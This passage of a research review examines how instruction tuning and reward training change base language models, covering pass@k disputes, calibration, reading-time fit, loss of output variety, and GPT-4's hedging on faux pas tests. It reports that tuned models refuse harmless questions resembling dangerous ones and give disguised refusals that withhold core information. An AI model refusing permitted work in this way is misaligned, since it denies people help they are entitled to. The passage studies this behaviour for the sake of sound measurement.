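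Prompting avoids this ambiguity because it doesn't change the parameters. The method in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), called URIAL, puts a few questions with carefully styled answers before the user's question. With three such examples, which took up 1,011 tokens, the base version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored an average of 4.63 for its answers. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which its developer had tuned with SFT, scored 4.44. The tuned model also answered incorrectly that Facebook had not changed its name, an error the paper attributes to forgetting caused by tuning.

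URIAL is good evidence that a strong base model already has most of what it needs to behave like an assistant. But Mistral-7B-Instruct was only one tuned model, and answering ordinary requests well is different from solving hard problems, which the later dispute is about.

### Counting a success in any of many tries

Researchers who suspect that a base model has a rare ability can let it try repeatedly. They call the probability that at least one of k answers is right pass@k. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time looks incapable on one try, but its pass@100 is

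1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

In practice, a researcher collects n answers, finds that c of them are right, and works out what share of all possible sets of k answers would include a right one. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If one answer in four is right, three of the six possible pairs include it, and pass@2 is 50%.

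Pass@k is uninformative when guessing is easy. On a question with two choices, coin flips give a right answer within five tries 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). A high pass@k score on the question about Sean's book therefore doesn't show that a model understands the story. *INFUSER* (2026) excluded purely multiple-choice tests from its pass@k comparison for this reason.

Short numerical answers have the same weakness in a milder form. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes a test set with only 30 different answers, on which a base model reached a perfect pass@k after 8,192 tries. Much of the dispute relies on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition whose answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would find the answer to a given problem within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Models don't guess uniformly, but a high pass@1024 on AIME is weak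 evidence that a model can solve the problems until somebody has read its reasoning.

### Base models with hundreds of tries

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k to test whether RLVR teaches models to solve new problems. The rewards came from automatic checks of the final answer. For mathematics, the researchers compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, against versions trained with RLVR directly after pretraining. Both got the same prompts, without worked examples.

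The RLVR models were more accurate on a single try, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics test as the number of tries rose into the tens and hundreds. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 tries. In a separate training run, the single-try success rate on the training problems (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) fell. On AIME, a base model could solve nearly every problem that its RLVR version could.

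The researchers checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model got right less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 such problems on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and to five of six on AIME, a harder test, leaving out an ambiguous case. Guessing explains few of these successes, although the AIME sample is small.

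Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes a model find solutions more efficiently without extending what it can solve. They got a different result from distillation, which is SFT on a stronger model's solutions. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored higher than its base model across the range of k. On this evidence, we can infer much less about a model's own pretraining from a passing score if the model was distilled than if it only had RLVR.

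Their code and image experiments are less relevant here, since most of those models had been through instruction tuning before the RLVR began.

### What the gain consists of

Some of the improvement in RLVR scores comes from better answer formatting. Formatting accounted for most of the early gain in a 1.5-billion-parameter model studied in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers graded the model strictly, requiring the right answer inside the markers that the training rewarded, and leniently, accepting the right answer in any form. A short period of RLVR raised the strict score from 5.0% to 17.5% but changed the lenient score much less. The researchers then took the original model and, as it ran, strengthened a few internal signals that the training had amplified, mostly to do with formatting. This raised its strict score to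 19.2%.

In another test, Du and colleagues selected 29 GSM8K problems that a small mathematics model got wrong before RLVR and right afterward. Given 64 tries at each problem, the pre-RLVR model solved all 29. However, it was already right on nearly a quarter of single tries, so the problems were not far beyond its ability. When the team trained the first model for 2,000 more steps, its lenient score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which suggests that its reasoning improved as well as its formatting.

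In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which tokens account for the difference between Qwen3-4B-Base and its RLVR version. They ran the two models together on 120 AIME problems. Where the models' most probable next tokens differed, they used the RLVR model's token, and elsewhere they used the base model's. About 4% of the tokens came from the RLVR model.

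| How the answer was produced | Right on one try |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model, using its own top choice where the two disagreed | 14.7% |
| Base model, using the RLVR model's choice where the two disagreed | 18.4% |
| RLVR model alone | 19.3% |

Starting the solution with "Alright" recovered about a third of the gain. This takes no training and can't teach the model any mathematics, so that third is elicitation on any definition. The base model also began with "Alright" when made to use its own top choices. The rest of the gain is harder to classify, because the base model could write 96% of a better solution but couldn't pick the remaining 4% itself. One could say that RLVR added only a few decisions, or that making the right decisions at those points is most of what it means to be good at mathematics.

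Zhang and colleagues also tested whether RLVR only makes the base model's most likely answers more likely. They used a sampling method that favors answers to which the base model already assigns high probability. This method raised scores by two to four points on MATH-500 but produced no consistent gain on AIME, which is harder. The reward adds information about which answers are right that the base model's probabilities don't contain.

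### Evidence that training can add something

The main objections to Yue and colleagues' work are that they stopped training too early or tested the wrong problems. In a 2025 paper on a method called ProRL, Liu and colleagues trained for longer and reported gains beyond what the base model could achieve. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), those gains came on tasks that the base model was bad at, such as letter puzzles. *RL Grokking Recipe* itself reports that a model reached a perfect score on a family of invented problems after reinforcement learning in stages.

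Invented problems have an advantage over AIME because the researcher can control what the model knows before reinforcement learning. Nobody knows everything that went into Qwen's pretraining, so when an RLVR model does something surprising, it is hard to rule out that the base model had learned it from a web page. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught models individual functions, f and g, without showing them the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then helped the models learn the combination, and they could use the skill in new settings.

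Wang and colleagues trained models on single operations in four made-up systems of algebra, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. In one system, a state is three letters, and combining two states means adding the letters position by position, starting again at A after Z. Before training, the models had failed some of the test problems in all 128 tries. After training, they could solve 22.6% of those problems at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%. A problem failed 128 times could still have a true success rate of up to about 2%, so the models may already have been able to solve a few of these occasionally. A bigger problem for drawing conclusions about pretraining is that most of the study's "base" models had already been through instruction tuning.

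Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) ran the cleanest experiment, in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They invented a grammar with rules such as "replace *dff* with *b*" and pretrained a small model from scratch on chains of single replacements. They then gave it long strings to reduce to one target letter, rewarding it only for a correctly formatted answer that ended in that letter. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time would have taken more than the 256 tokens the model could write.

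Given 1,024 tries, the pretrained model solved 17.5% of 80 held-out problems and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 tries. It had learned to merge steps, so if one rule turns *ae* into *c* and another turns *bc* into *a*, it could go from *bae* to *a* in a single move. The pretrained model might have solved more of the problems with a higher token limit, but the merged steps were still new. The pretraining data contained none of them, and the researchers could check each one against the grammar.

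Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried a simpler method, in which the model imitates its own successful answers. This resembles part of FeedME, the method behind text-davinci-002. The model improved faster at first, then leveled off. A successful answer can contain an invalid step that happened to do no harm, and imitation copies the bad step with the good ones. GRPO also learns from failures, so it makes steps that are common in failed answers less likely. The difference between imitating top-rated answers and reinforcement learning is larger here than FeedME's gradient formula suggests, because that formula gave failures a weight of zero.

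Cai and colleagues looked for gains on ordinary mathematics in five starting models, most of which were already tuned. Plain RLVR changed average pass@256 by −0.5 points, which agrees well with Yue and colleagues' results. The team then tried three rounds of training. In each round, they found problems near or beyond the model's limit, gave it a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then applied RLVR. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models. The result shows that a little outside help may be enough to make reward training productive, but reward alone didn't create the ability, because the worked solutions brought in outside information.

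These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A short run of RLVR on familiar kinds of mathematics mostly makes a model produce solutions it could already find. Longer training, or training on tasks with parts the model can practice separately, can produce solutions it would almost never have found. How much a model gains also depends on its pretraining. *Primitives and Paths* cites experiments in which models that didn't check their work or backtrack after a mistake gained less from the same reinforcement learning, and gained more after extra pretraining on text that showed checking and backtracking. A base model can therefore fail a test even though it has already learned from text much of what its tuned version uses to pass.

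### How far this applies to human feedback

All the RLVR studies from Yue and colleagues onward use automatic checks to reward answers. Of the earlier work, only the GPT-4 comparison measures a model before and after RLHF. LIMA trained a model on example answers without ratings, and URIAL used prompting without any training.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives one mathematical objective for both RLHF and RLVR, which differ only in the source of the reward, but notes that practical algorithms only approximate this objective. In both, the model learns from answers it writes itself, so a behavior it never produces is hard to reward. This part of the RLVR evidence also applies to RLHF.

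RLHF and RLVR often differ in whether they penalize moving away from the starting model. InstructGPT's training included this penalty, but Yue and colleagues left it out of their comparison of training algorithms, as some recent RLVR methods do. Without the penalty (β = 0), the optimum puts all the probability on the best-rewarded answers, however rare they were at first. A strong penalty should leave RLHF less room to add abilities and preserve more of the base model's rare solutions. But when Yue and colleagues restored a small penalty, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower, so the formula poorly predicts a penalty's effect in practice.

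A reward model also gives every answer its own score. If a model gives eight wrong answers to a mathematics problem, an automatic check scores them all zero and the model learns nothing from them, but a reward model will rate some above others. Those differences in score can move the model gradually toward a right answer, which RLVR with all-or-nothing rewards can't do, but they can also move it toward wrong answers that people like.

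For psychological tests, the most important difference between RLVR and RLHF is the information in the reward. In RLVR, an automatic check compares a mathematics answer with a number in an answer key, whereas in RLHF, labelers draw on their own understanding of people to rank responses. Evidence that RLVR adds little to a model's mathematical ability is therefore poor evidence that RLHF adds little to its understanding of other minds.

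## How tuning changes the probabilities that researchers measure

Tuning changes a model's probabilities even if it adds no ability. Researchers often infer abilities from these probabilities, such as the log odds on a false belief task. The same probability can mean different things before and after tuning.

Suppose that 70% of the pretraining passages like the one about Sean's book continue with "box" and 30% with "basket". Pretraining penalizes a model by the negative log of the probability it gave to the word that came next. If the model gives "box" a probability of p and "basket" the rest, its average penalty on these passages is

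−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

The average training loss is smallest when p, the model's probability for "box", is 0.7, the share of passages that say "box". A higher p would lower the loss slightly on those passages but raise it more on the ones that say "basket". So a base model's probability for a word is an estimate of how often text continues with that word.

Reward training doesn't have this balance. If the model earns 1 for writing the word that matches the passage and 0 for the other word, its average reward is

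0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

which keeps rising until p reaches 1. The penalty for moving away from the starting model stops p short of that. With β at 0.2, the reweighting formula for RLHF puts the optimum at about 95%. A tuned model may therefore give 95% where its base model gave 70%, and a researcher who doesn't know the rewards and β can't convert one number into the other.

### Calibration

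A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. To check this, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by how many answers fall in each bin:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

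For example, suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 50 of them it is 90% confident and gets 35 (70%) right. On the other 50 it is 60% confident and gets 30 (60%) right. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. A low ECE doesn't imply high accuracy, since a model that gives each of four options 25% on every question can be perfectly calibrated while only guessing.

According to OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the base model's confidence generally matched its accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Tuning made this calibration significantly worse. But GPT-4's average exam score was almost the same before and after RLHF, so a researcher who counted only right answers would have missed the change.

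*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six open base models with their tuned versions on MMLU. The researchers ran each tuned model with the base model's plain prompt and again in the usual chat format, to separate the effect of the training from that of the format. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) in each case.

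| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

In the chat format, the tuned models were nearly five points more accurate on average than the base models, but all were worse calibrated. Most of the loss in calibration also appeared with the plain prompt, so the chat format explains only a small part of it.

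The same loss of calibration appears when models answer in their own words. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked models each question several times and grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but tuned models were not.

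Base models also lost their calibration when they reasoned step by step before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to the way pretraining corrects overconfidence. If a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time, it can lower its training penalty by moving some probability away from its top answer. To do that, it has to predict, before it writes the first word, which answer it will reach. This is hard if the answer depends on reasoning it hasn't written yet. Researchers therefore can't assume that a base model's confidence matches its accuracy on every kind of test.

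Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute the overconfidence of tuned models to "preference collapse". If 70% of labelers prefer one answer to another, training on their preferences tends to give the preferred answer more than 70% of the two answers' combined probability. On multiple-choice questions, the model then puts most of its probability on one letter, whether or not it is right. Grading may also contribute. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a score of zero, the same as a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing.

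Reward training doesn't always make calibration worse. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), a Llama 3 model had an ECE of 0.21 on a commonsense test after SFT and 0.17 after PPO. The ECE was 0.05 with a version of PPO designed to correct the reward's effect on confidence.

### Whether calibration can be repaired

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's log odds by one number, chosen using questions with known answers. Xiao and colleagues tried this on four tuned models that they had selected for poor calibration. For a Mistral model, it reduced the ECE from 0.20 to 0.08. Fine-tuning the model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions reduced the ECE to 0.07 and made the model slightly more accurate. Across all four models, fine-tuning reduced the ECE from 0.14–0.20 to 0.02–0.07.

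Researchers can also ask a model how confident it is. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's stated confidence was much better calibrated than its token probabilities. But when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked their six tuned models for a percentage, the average ECE was 0.61. They asked about each of the four options separately, and only one option was correct, so a model that answered 85% every time would be 60 points too high on average. Presenting the answer as the user's instead of the model's own reduced the error by 10 to 26 points on average, depending on how they asked for confidence.

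Researchers can also correct stated confidence afterward. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) fitted a correction to 1,000 examples from a dataset of emotional arousal in text, which reduced DeepSeek-V3.2's calibration error from 0.53 to about 0.03.

After these repairs, answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Researchers who study learning from text need probabilities that match how often text continues a given way, which the repairs don't provide. Temperature scaling also multiplies every log odds by the same factor, so it can't undo tuning that affected one story about Sean more than another.

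### Surprisal and reading times

Psychologists also use a model's probabilities to study reading, where there is no right answer to calibrate against. People tend to slow down at words they don't expect. Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is:

surprisal = −log₂(probability of the word, given the words before it)

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits.

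To measure how well a model's surprisals predict reading times, researchers fit two regressions. The first predicts how long people spend on each word from features such as its length and how common it is. The second adds surprisal. The improvement in fit, measured as the increase in average log-likelihood per word, is called the model's psychometric predictive power.

In *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023) measured how well 26 models, seven of them tuned, predict how people read. They used eye-tracking data from the Dundee Corpus and self-paced reading times from the Natural Stories Corpus. They concluded that tuning often makes a model's predictions worse. But their scores for surprisal, where higher is better, are more favorable to tuning than this conclusion suggests.

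| Model | Dundee, base | Dundee, tuned | Natural Stories, base | Natural Stories, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | 10.33 | 8.97 | 6.41 | 7.07 |
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 9.44 | 9.13 | 5.44 | 5.93 |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion | 8.21 | 8.67 | 4.51 | 5.60 |
| Falcon, 7 billion | 9.08 | 11.18 | 7.61 | 8.54 |
| Falcon, 40 billion | 8.53 | 9.06 | 5.35 | 5.49 |

The tuned model did better in eight of these ten comparisons. The other two tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, did worse than davinci-002 on both corpora. But davinci-002 is not the base model of text-davinci-002, so at least the comparison between those two doesn't isolate the effect of tuning.

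Tuning did more harm to predictions based on entropy, which averages surprisal over all the words that could come next. For the five models in the table, the tuned version did better in only 7 of 20 comparisons. Overconfidence may be the cause here too. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one word at almost every point in a text, its entropy stays close to zero and can't distinguish easy passages from hard ones.

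Kuribayashi and colleagues got stronger evidence by comparing tuned models with base models that predict text equally well. They measured prediction by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal, so higher perplexity means worse predictions. Base models with higher perplexity fit human reading times better. The smallest OPT model, with 125 million parameters, scored 15.65 on Dundee, almost twice the score of LLaMA-2's 70-billion-parameter base model. A likely reason is that large models predict words that human readers don't.

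Tuning doubled the perplexity of the smallest LLaMA-2 model on Dundee, from 76 to 153. A base model with perplexity that high would probably fit reading times better, but this model's fit got worse. Of the 34 results for tuned models, 32 were below the trend for base models. The results come from seven models and two corpora, so they are far from independent, but they suggest that tuning makes a model worse at predicting text without making it more like human readers, as would usually happen. Some prompts improved the tuned models' fit, though small base models still did better.

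Aw, Montariol and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain*, also found that tuning had mixed effects. They correlated surprisal-based scores with the Natural Stories reading times. For half of the models, tuning reduced the correlation or left it unchanged. The overlap in reading data makes this only a partial replication.

In both studies, the developers had tuned the models to give useful answers. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) proposes fine-tuning a model directly on reading times so that its surprisals track them more closely.

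### Brain recordings

Aw and colleagues found a clearer benefit from tuning when they compared models with brain activity. They gave models the same stories and sentences that people had read or heard in a brain scanner. They fitted a regression to predict the brain signals from each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. They then tested the regression on signals they had held back. The correlation between predicted and actual signals was 6.2% higher for tuned models on average. For example, LLaMA-13B scored 0.220 and Vicuna-13B, a tuned version of it, scored 0.229.

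Part of the gain came from the additional text. The researchers tuned LLaMA-7B on the same examples with and without the instructions. Its score rose in both cases, but more with the instructions.

This result is compatible with the reading results because the two tests use different parts of the model. Tuning can make useful information easier to find in the activations while making the output probabilities worse estimates of how text continues. The result also provides little evidence about human feedback, since StableVicuna-13B is the only model that the paper describes as trained with RLHF. Each experiment used recordings from only five to nine people.

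Later results are mixed. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Vicuna and Alpaca, another tuned LLaMA model, were no better than base models at predicting brain activity during reading. But *Task-conditioned probing of instruction-tuned multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports that tuning improved the match with brain activity for models that process video as well as text.

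The content of the tuning may matter. *Improve Language Model and Brain Alignment via Associative Memory* (2025) cites earlier work in which ordinary instruction tuning did not improve models' match with brain activity. But when the researchers tuned LLaMA-2 on 1,000 examples of what a passage might bring to mind, its match with brain regions involved in associative memory improved by 2% to 7%.

### Loss of variety

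If tuning concentrates a model's probability on one answer, the model will give that answer repeatedly. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Robert Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF helped models more than SFT did with unfamiliar inputs but made their outputs less varied. *PRISM* (2026) cites later studies in which models repeated themselves, resembled one another and reused the same solution patterns. When a model reuses solution patterns, a researcher gains less from giving it more tries, which may be why pass@256 fell during RLVR in the experiment by Yue and colleagues.

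One cause is the reward itself, which can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong one in the model. In the reweighting formula, if β is 0.1 and one answer's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other's is multiplied by e², or about 7.4.

Raters may also prefer typical text, an explanation for reduced variety that Jiayi Zhang and colleagues proposed in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025). As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarizes it, people systematically favor familiar text over novel text, so the preference data would reduce variety whatever algorithm a developer used.

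The reweighting formula shows how this could happen. Suppose that raters add α log p(y) to the reward because they like typical answers, where p(y) is again an answer's starting probability. If the answers are otherwise equally good, each one's new probability is proportional to

p(y) × exp(α log p(y) / β) = p(y)^(1 + α/β)

With α at 0.2 and β at 0.1, the exponent is 3. Suppose people find three jokes equally funny, and the model tells them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time before tuning. After tuning, it tells them 78%, 17% and 5% of the time.

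### Whether the variety is lost or hidden

In this example, the tuned model can still produce the other two jokes, and a researcher who knew the exponent could recover the original percentages. In practice, nobody knows the exponent, and the reward also reflects real differences in quality. An answer that tuning makes rare enough is effectively lost, as with rare solutions to mathematics problems.

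Verbalized Sampling tries to recover the variety lost in tuning by changing the prompt. The researcher asks the model for several answers, for example five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the list includes jokes that the model would almost never tell when asked for just one, tuning had made them unlikely without removing the model's ability to produce them.

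This method may not depend on the stated probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares it with asking for all the answers at once. On a set of simple questions, with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers with the plain request and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. Evidently, a tuned model can still produce a wide range of answers to simple questions if a prompt asks for them.

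It is easier to recover the range of answers a model gave before tuning than their proportions. When a model writes "probability: 0.35" beside a joke, the number is itself generated text and need not match how often people tell that joke or how often the base model would. A researcher could check the stated probabilities against repeated samples from the base model. Tuning may also make prompts less effective. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) distinguishes the collapse of a model's default answers from a loss of "in-context steerability", or how far a prompt can change them.

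### Repeated samples as participants

Some researchers run a model many times and treat each run as a separate participant. Suppose that one of them gives a tuned model 12 false belief stories 100 times each. The model gives the same answer to a story every time and gets nine stories right, so 900 of its 1,200 answers are correct. If the answers were independent, the standard error of this 75% score would be

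√(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,200) ≈ 1.3 percentage points

But each story's 100 answers contain no more information than one answer. The experiment really has 12 data points, which makes the standard error 12.5 points. Usually the answers to a story are similar without being identical. If ρ is the correlation between them, the effective number of answers is

1,200 / (1 + 99ρ)

Even with a ρ of 0.1, 1,200 answers give only about as much information as 110 independent ones. Running the model more times adds very little, so adding stories is much more useful.

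Narrow answers also exaggerate standardized differences between conditions. Suppose that people rate a character's blame at 4.0 on average in one version of a story and 4.5 in another, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The standardized effect size, which is the difference divided by the standard deviation, is 0.33. A tuned model could match both averages, but if its ratings had a standard deviation of 0.3, its effect size would be 1.67, five times as large as the one in people.

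## Answering habits learned from human raters

Tuning can also teach a model habits that have little to do with the ability under test, such as hedging, agreeing with the user or explaining at length. Raters like some of these habits, and training leads the model to use them on questions that no rater read. On a psychological test, these habits can raise or lower the score.

### How a preference becomes a score

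Suppose that a model writes two answers to a question about what a character in a story knew. One picks an explanation, and the other points out that the story doesn't settle the matter. If 60% of labelers prefer the cautious answer, a reward model fitted to their choices scores it higher by the log odds of that preference:

log(0.6 / 0.4) = log 1.5 ≈ 0.41

The reward model also has to score answers that nobody ranked, so it relies on features they share with the ranked ones, such as the words "it is unclear". RLHF then makes answers with those features more common. By the reweighting formula, with β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a cautious answer by

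exp(log 1.5 / 0.1) = 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58

A model that hedged on 20% of such questions before training would hedge on 94% of them at the optimum.

The effect on a test score depends on the answer key. The model now fails nearly every item if the key requires a definite answer, but scores very well if the questions can't be answered from the story. Its understanding of stories may be the same in both cases.

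### GPT-4 and the faux pas test

A faux pas test uses stories in which someone gives offense without meaning to. In one, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the right answer to the equivalent question in every story is no.

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave this test to 51 people and to three chat models, with 15 sessions per model. GPT-4, tested in April 2023, matched or beat people on the study's four other tests. On this one it scored about 60% and people scored about 90%, according to a summary in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* by Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026). GPT-3.5 failed nearly every item. LLaMA2-70B-Chat, the weakest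 of the three models on the other tests, got a perfect score in all but one session.

Only two of 349 responses from the GPT models claimed that the speaker knew, and the great majority of errors were statements that the story didn't provide enough information. Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. The models might have failed to work out what the speaker knew, inferred several possibilities without ranking them, or identified the most likely explanation but avoided committing to it. The researchers call the third explanation the hyperconservatism hypothesis.

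When researchers asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't, instead of asking whether she knew, GPT-4 answered correctly every time. GPT-3.5 also improved greatly, though it needed an extra prompt on about 3% of items and missed the faux pas on about 9%.

The right answer was still always that the speaker didn't know, so a model that attributed ignorance to everyone would also have got a perfect score. The researchers therefore wrote six new stories with three endings each. In one story, Amanda meets Michael at a school reunion and gives no sign that she recognizes him as the awkward boy who wrote poetry. In one ending, she says she hopes that boy isn't coming, which suggests she doesn't know who Michael is. In another, she asks where the bar is, which gives no clue. In the third, she asks Michael whether he still writes poetry, which suggests she does know.

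GPT-4's answers shifted with the endings in the same direction as people's, but LLaMA2-70B-Chat's answers did not differ significantly between the ending with no clue and the one that implied knowledge. LLaMA2's perfect score on the original test may therefore have come from a bias toward attributing ignorance. GPT-4 had lost points on that test for being cautious.

GPT-4 still declined to choose more often than people did, even when the question asked only which explanation was likelier.

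| Ending of the story | People who chose neither | GPT-4 responses that chose neither |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests the speaker doesn't know | 4% (11 of 303) | 7% (6 of 90) |
| Gives no clue | 9% (28 of 303) | 47% (42 of 90) |
| Suggests the speaker knows | 0% (0 of 298) | 19% (17 of 90) |

### What the faux pas result leaves open

These experiments are good evidence that GPT-4 could use a story to judge what a speaker probably knew, but weaker evidence that it did so when it answered the original question. The researchers re-marked the original answers, giving credit whenever a model mentioned the right explanation as a possibility, and the scores barely rose. Perhaps GPT-4 compared the explanations only when asked to.

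The GPT models' explanations also leave room for doubt. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) sorts, in its supplement, the reasons the models gave for correct answers to the likelihood question. The most common kind was circular. For example, a model might explain that Lisa probably didn't know the curtains were new because she made her comment without realizing that Jill had just bought them.

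It is also debatable whether hedging was a mistake. One referee, whose comments appear in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* (2024), had the same doubts GPT-4 expressed about a story in which a guest insults an apple pie. Only 78% of the people in the study had given the expected answer to it. The researchers replaced that example with the story about the curtains, on which 92% of people agreed.

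The cause of the caution is even less certain. Strachan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's efforts to stop GPT-4 from making things up made it reluctant to commit to an answer. One referee blamed safety tuning outright. Another pointed out that interpreting a hint also requires going beyond the text, yet GPT-4 outscored people on hints. The researchers replied that GPT-4 was invited to speculate when asked about a hint but had to commit to an answer on the faux pas question. This explanation is plausible, but they drew the distinction after seeing the results.

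The same referee suggested comparing models with and without RLHF. The researchers added three LLaMA2 models, but all were chat versions, so the study still had no base model. If a base version of GPT-4 had given definite answers about the same stories, that would have been much stronger evidence that tuning caused the hedging. LLaMA2-70B-Chat never reported uncertainty in the experiment with three endings, so tuning a model for conversation doesn't always make it cautious.

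Holl-Etten and colleagues dealt with the problem by scoring accuracy and uncertainty separately. In November 2023, they tested GPT-4 on an adult version of the faux pas test and two other tests of social understanding. Its accuracy on the faux pas test was close to that of people, but across the tests up to 42% of its responses contained words such as "maybe". They had also worded their prompts to discourage vague answers, after the models offered several possibilities in pilot runs. Both the test and the prompts differed from those used by Strachan and colleagues, so we can't tell which difference made GPT-4 do better.

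*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) argues instead that models failed on another set of faux pas stories because they generalize poorly to situations that are rare in their training text. That may be true of those models and stories, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4 went from about 60% to a perfect score when only the wording of the question changed.

### Refusals

A refusal is harder to score than a hedge because it may contain no answer. A model tuned to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse harmless ones that resemble them. For example, it might refuse to answer a question about a false belief story in which a knife is hidden, but answer if the hidden object is a book.

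Refusals aren't always explicit. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) instructs its human evaluators to also count a response as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core information, or if it dwells on risks instead of addressing the request. A program that searches for "I can't help with that" would miss both kinds.

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 items, gets 64 right and refuses the other 20. Its score is 64% if the researcher counts refusals as errors and 80% if the researcher drops them. Without the habit of refusing, it could have scored anywhere from 64% to 84%, depending on how many of those 20 items it got right. A researcher who drops the refusals assumes that the refused items were as easy for the model as the rest, which is doubtful if they share a topic.

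### Fluent and thorough explanations

Raters comparing two explanations may prefer the longer or more polished one, especially if checking them takes effort. The reward model would then learn to favor length and polish along with correctness. Many psychological tests also give higher scores for full explanations, so a habit of writing long, polished answers can improve a model's score.

Two of the tests on which GPT-4 outscored people work this way. In the strange stories test, respondents explain why a character said something that wasn't literally true, and earn zero, one or two points depending on how full the explanation is and whether it mentions mental states. In the hinting test, a correct answer must state both what a remark means and what action it is meant to prompt. The original hinting test gives people a second chance if their first answer is incomplete, but Strachan and colleagues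 left this out.

People typed their answers into boxes that accepted as few as two characters. Someone who understood a hint could lose the point by writing only half of what it meant. On the false belief test, people's few errors were also typically incomplete answers, such as "He'll look in the room". GPT-4 may therefore have outscored people on hints and strange stories partly because its answers were more complete. A researcher could check this by asking people and models for the same amount of detail, or by letting people earn credit by answering a follow-up question. Nobody has shown that human raters taught GPT-4 to be thorough, and the study did not test whether they did.

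### Agreement with the user

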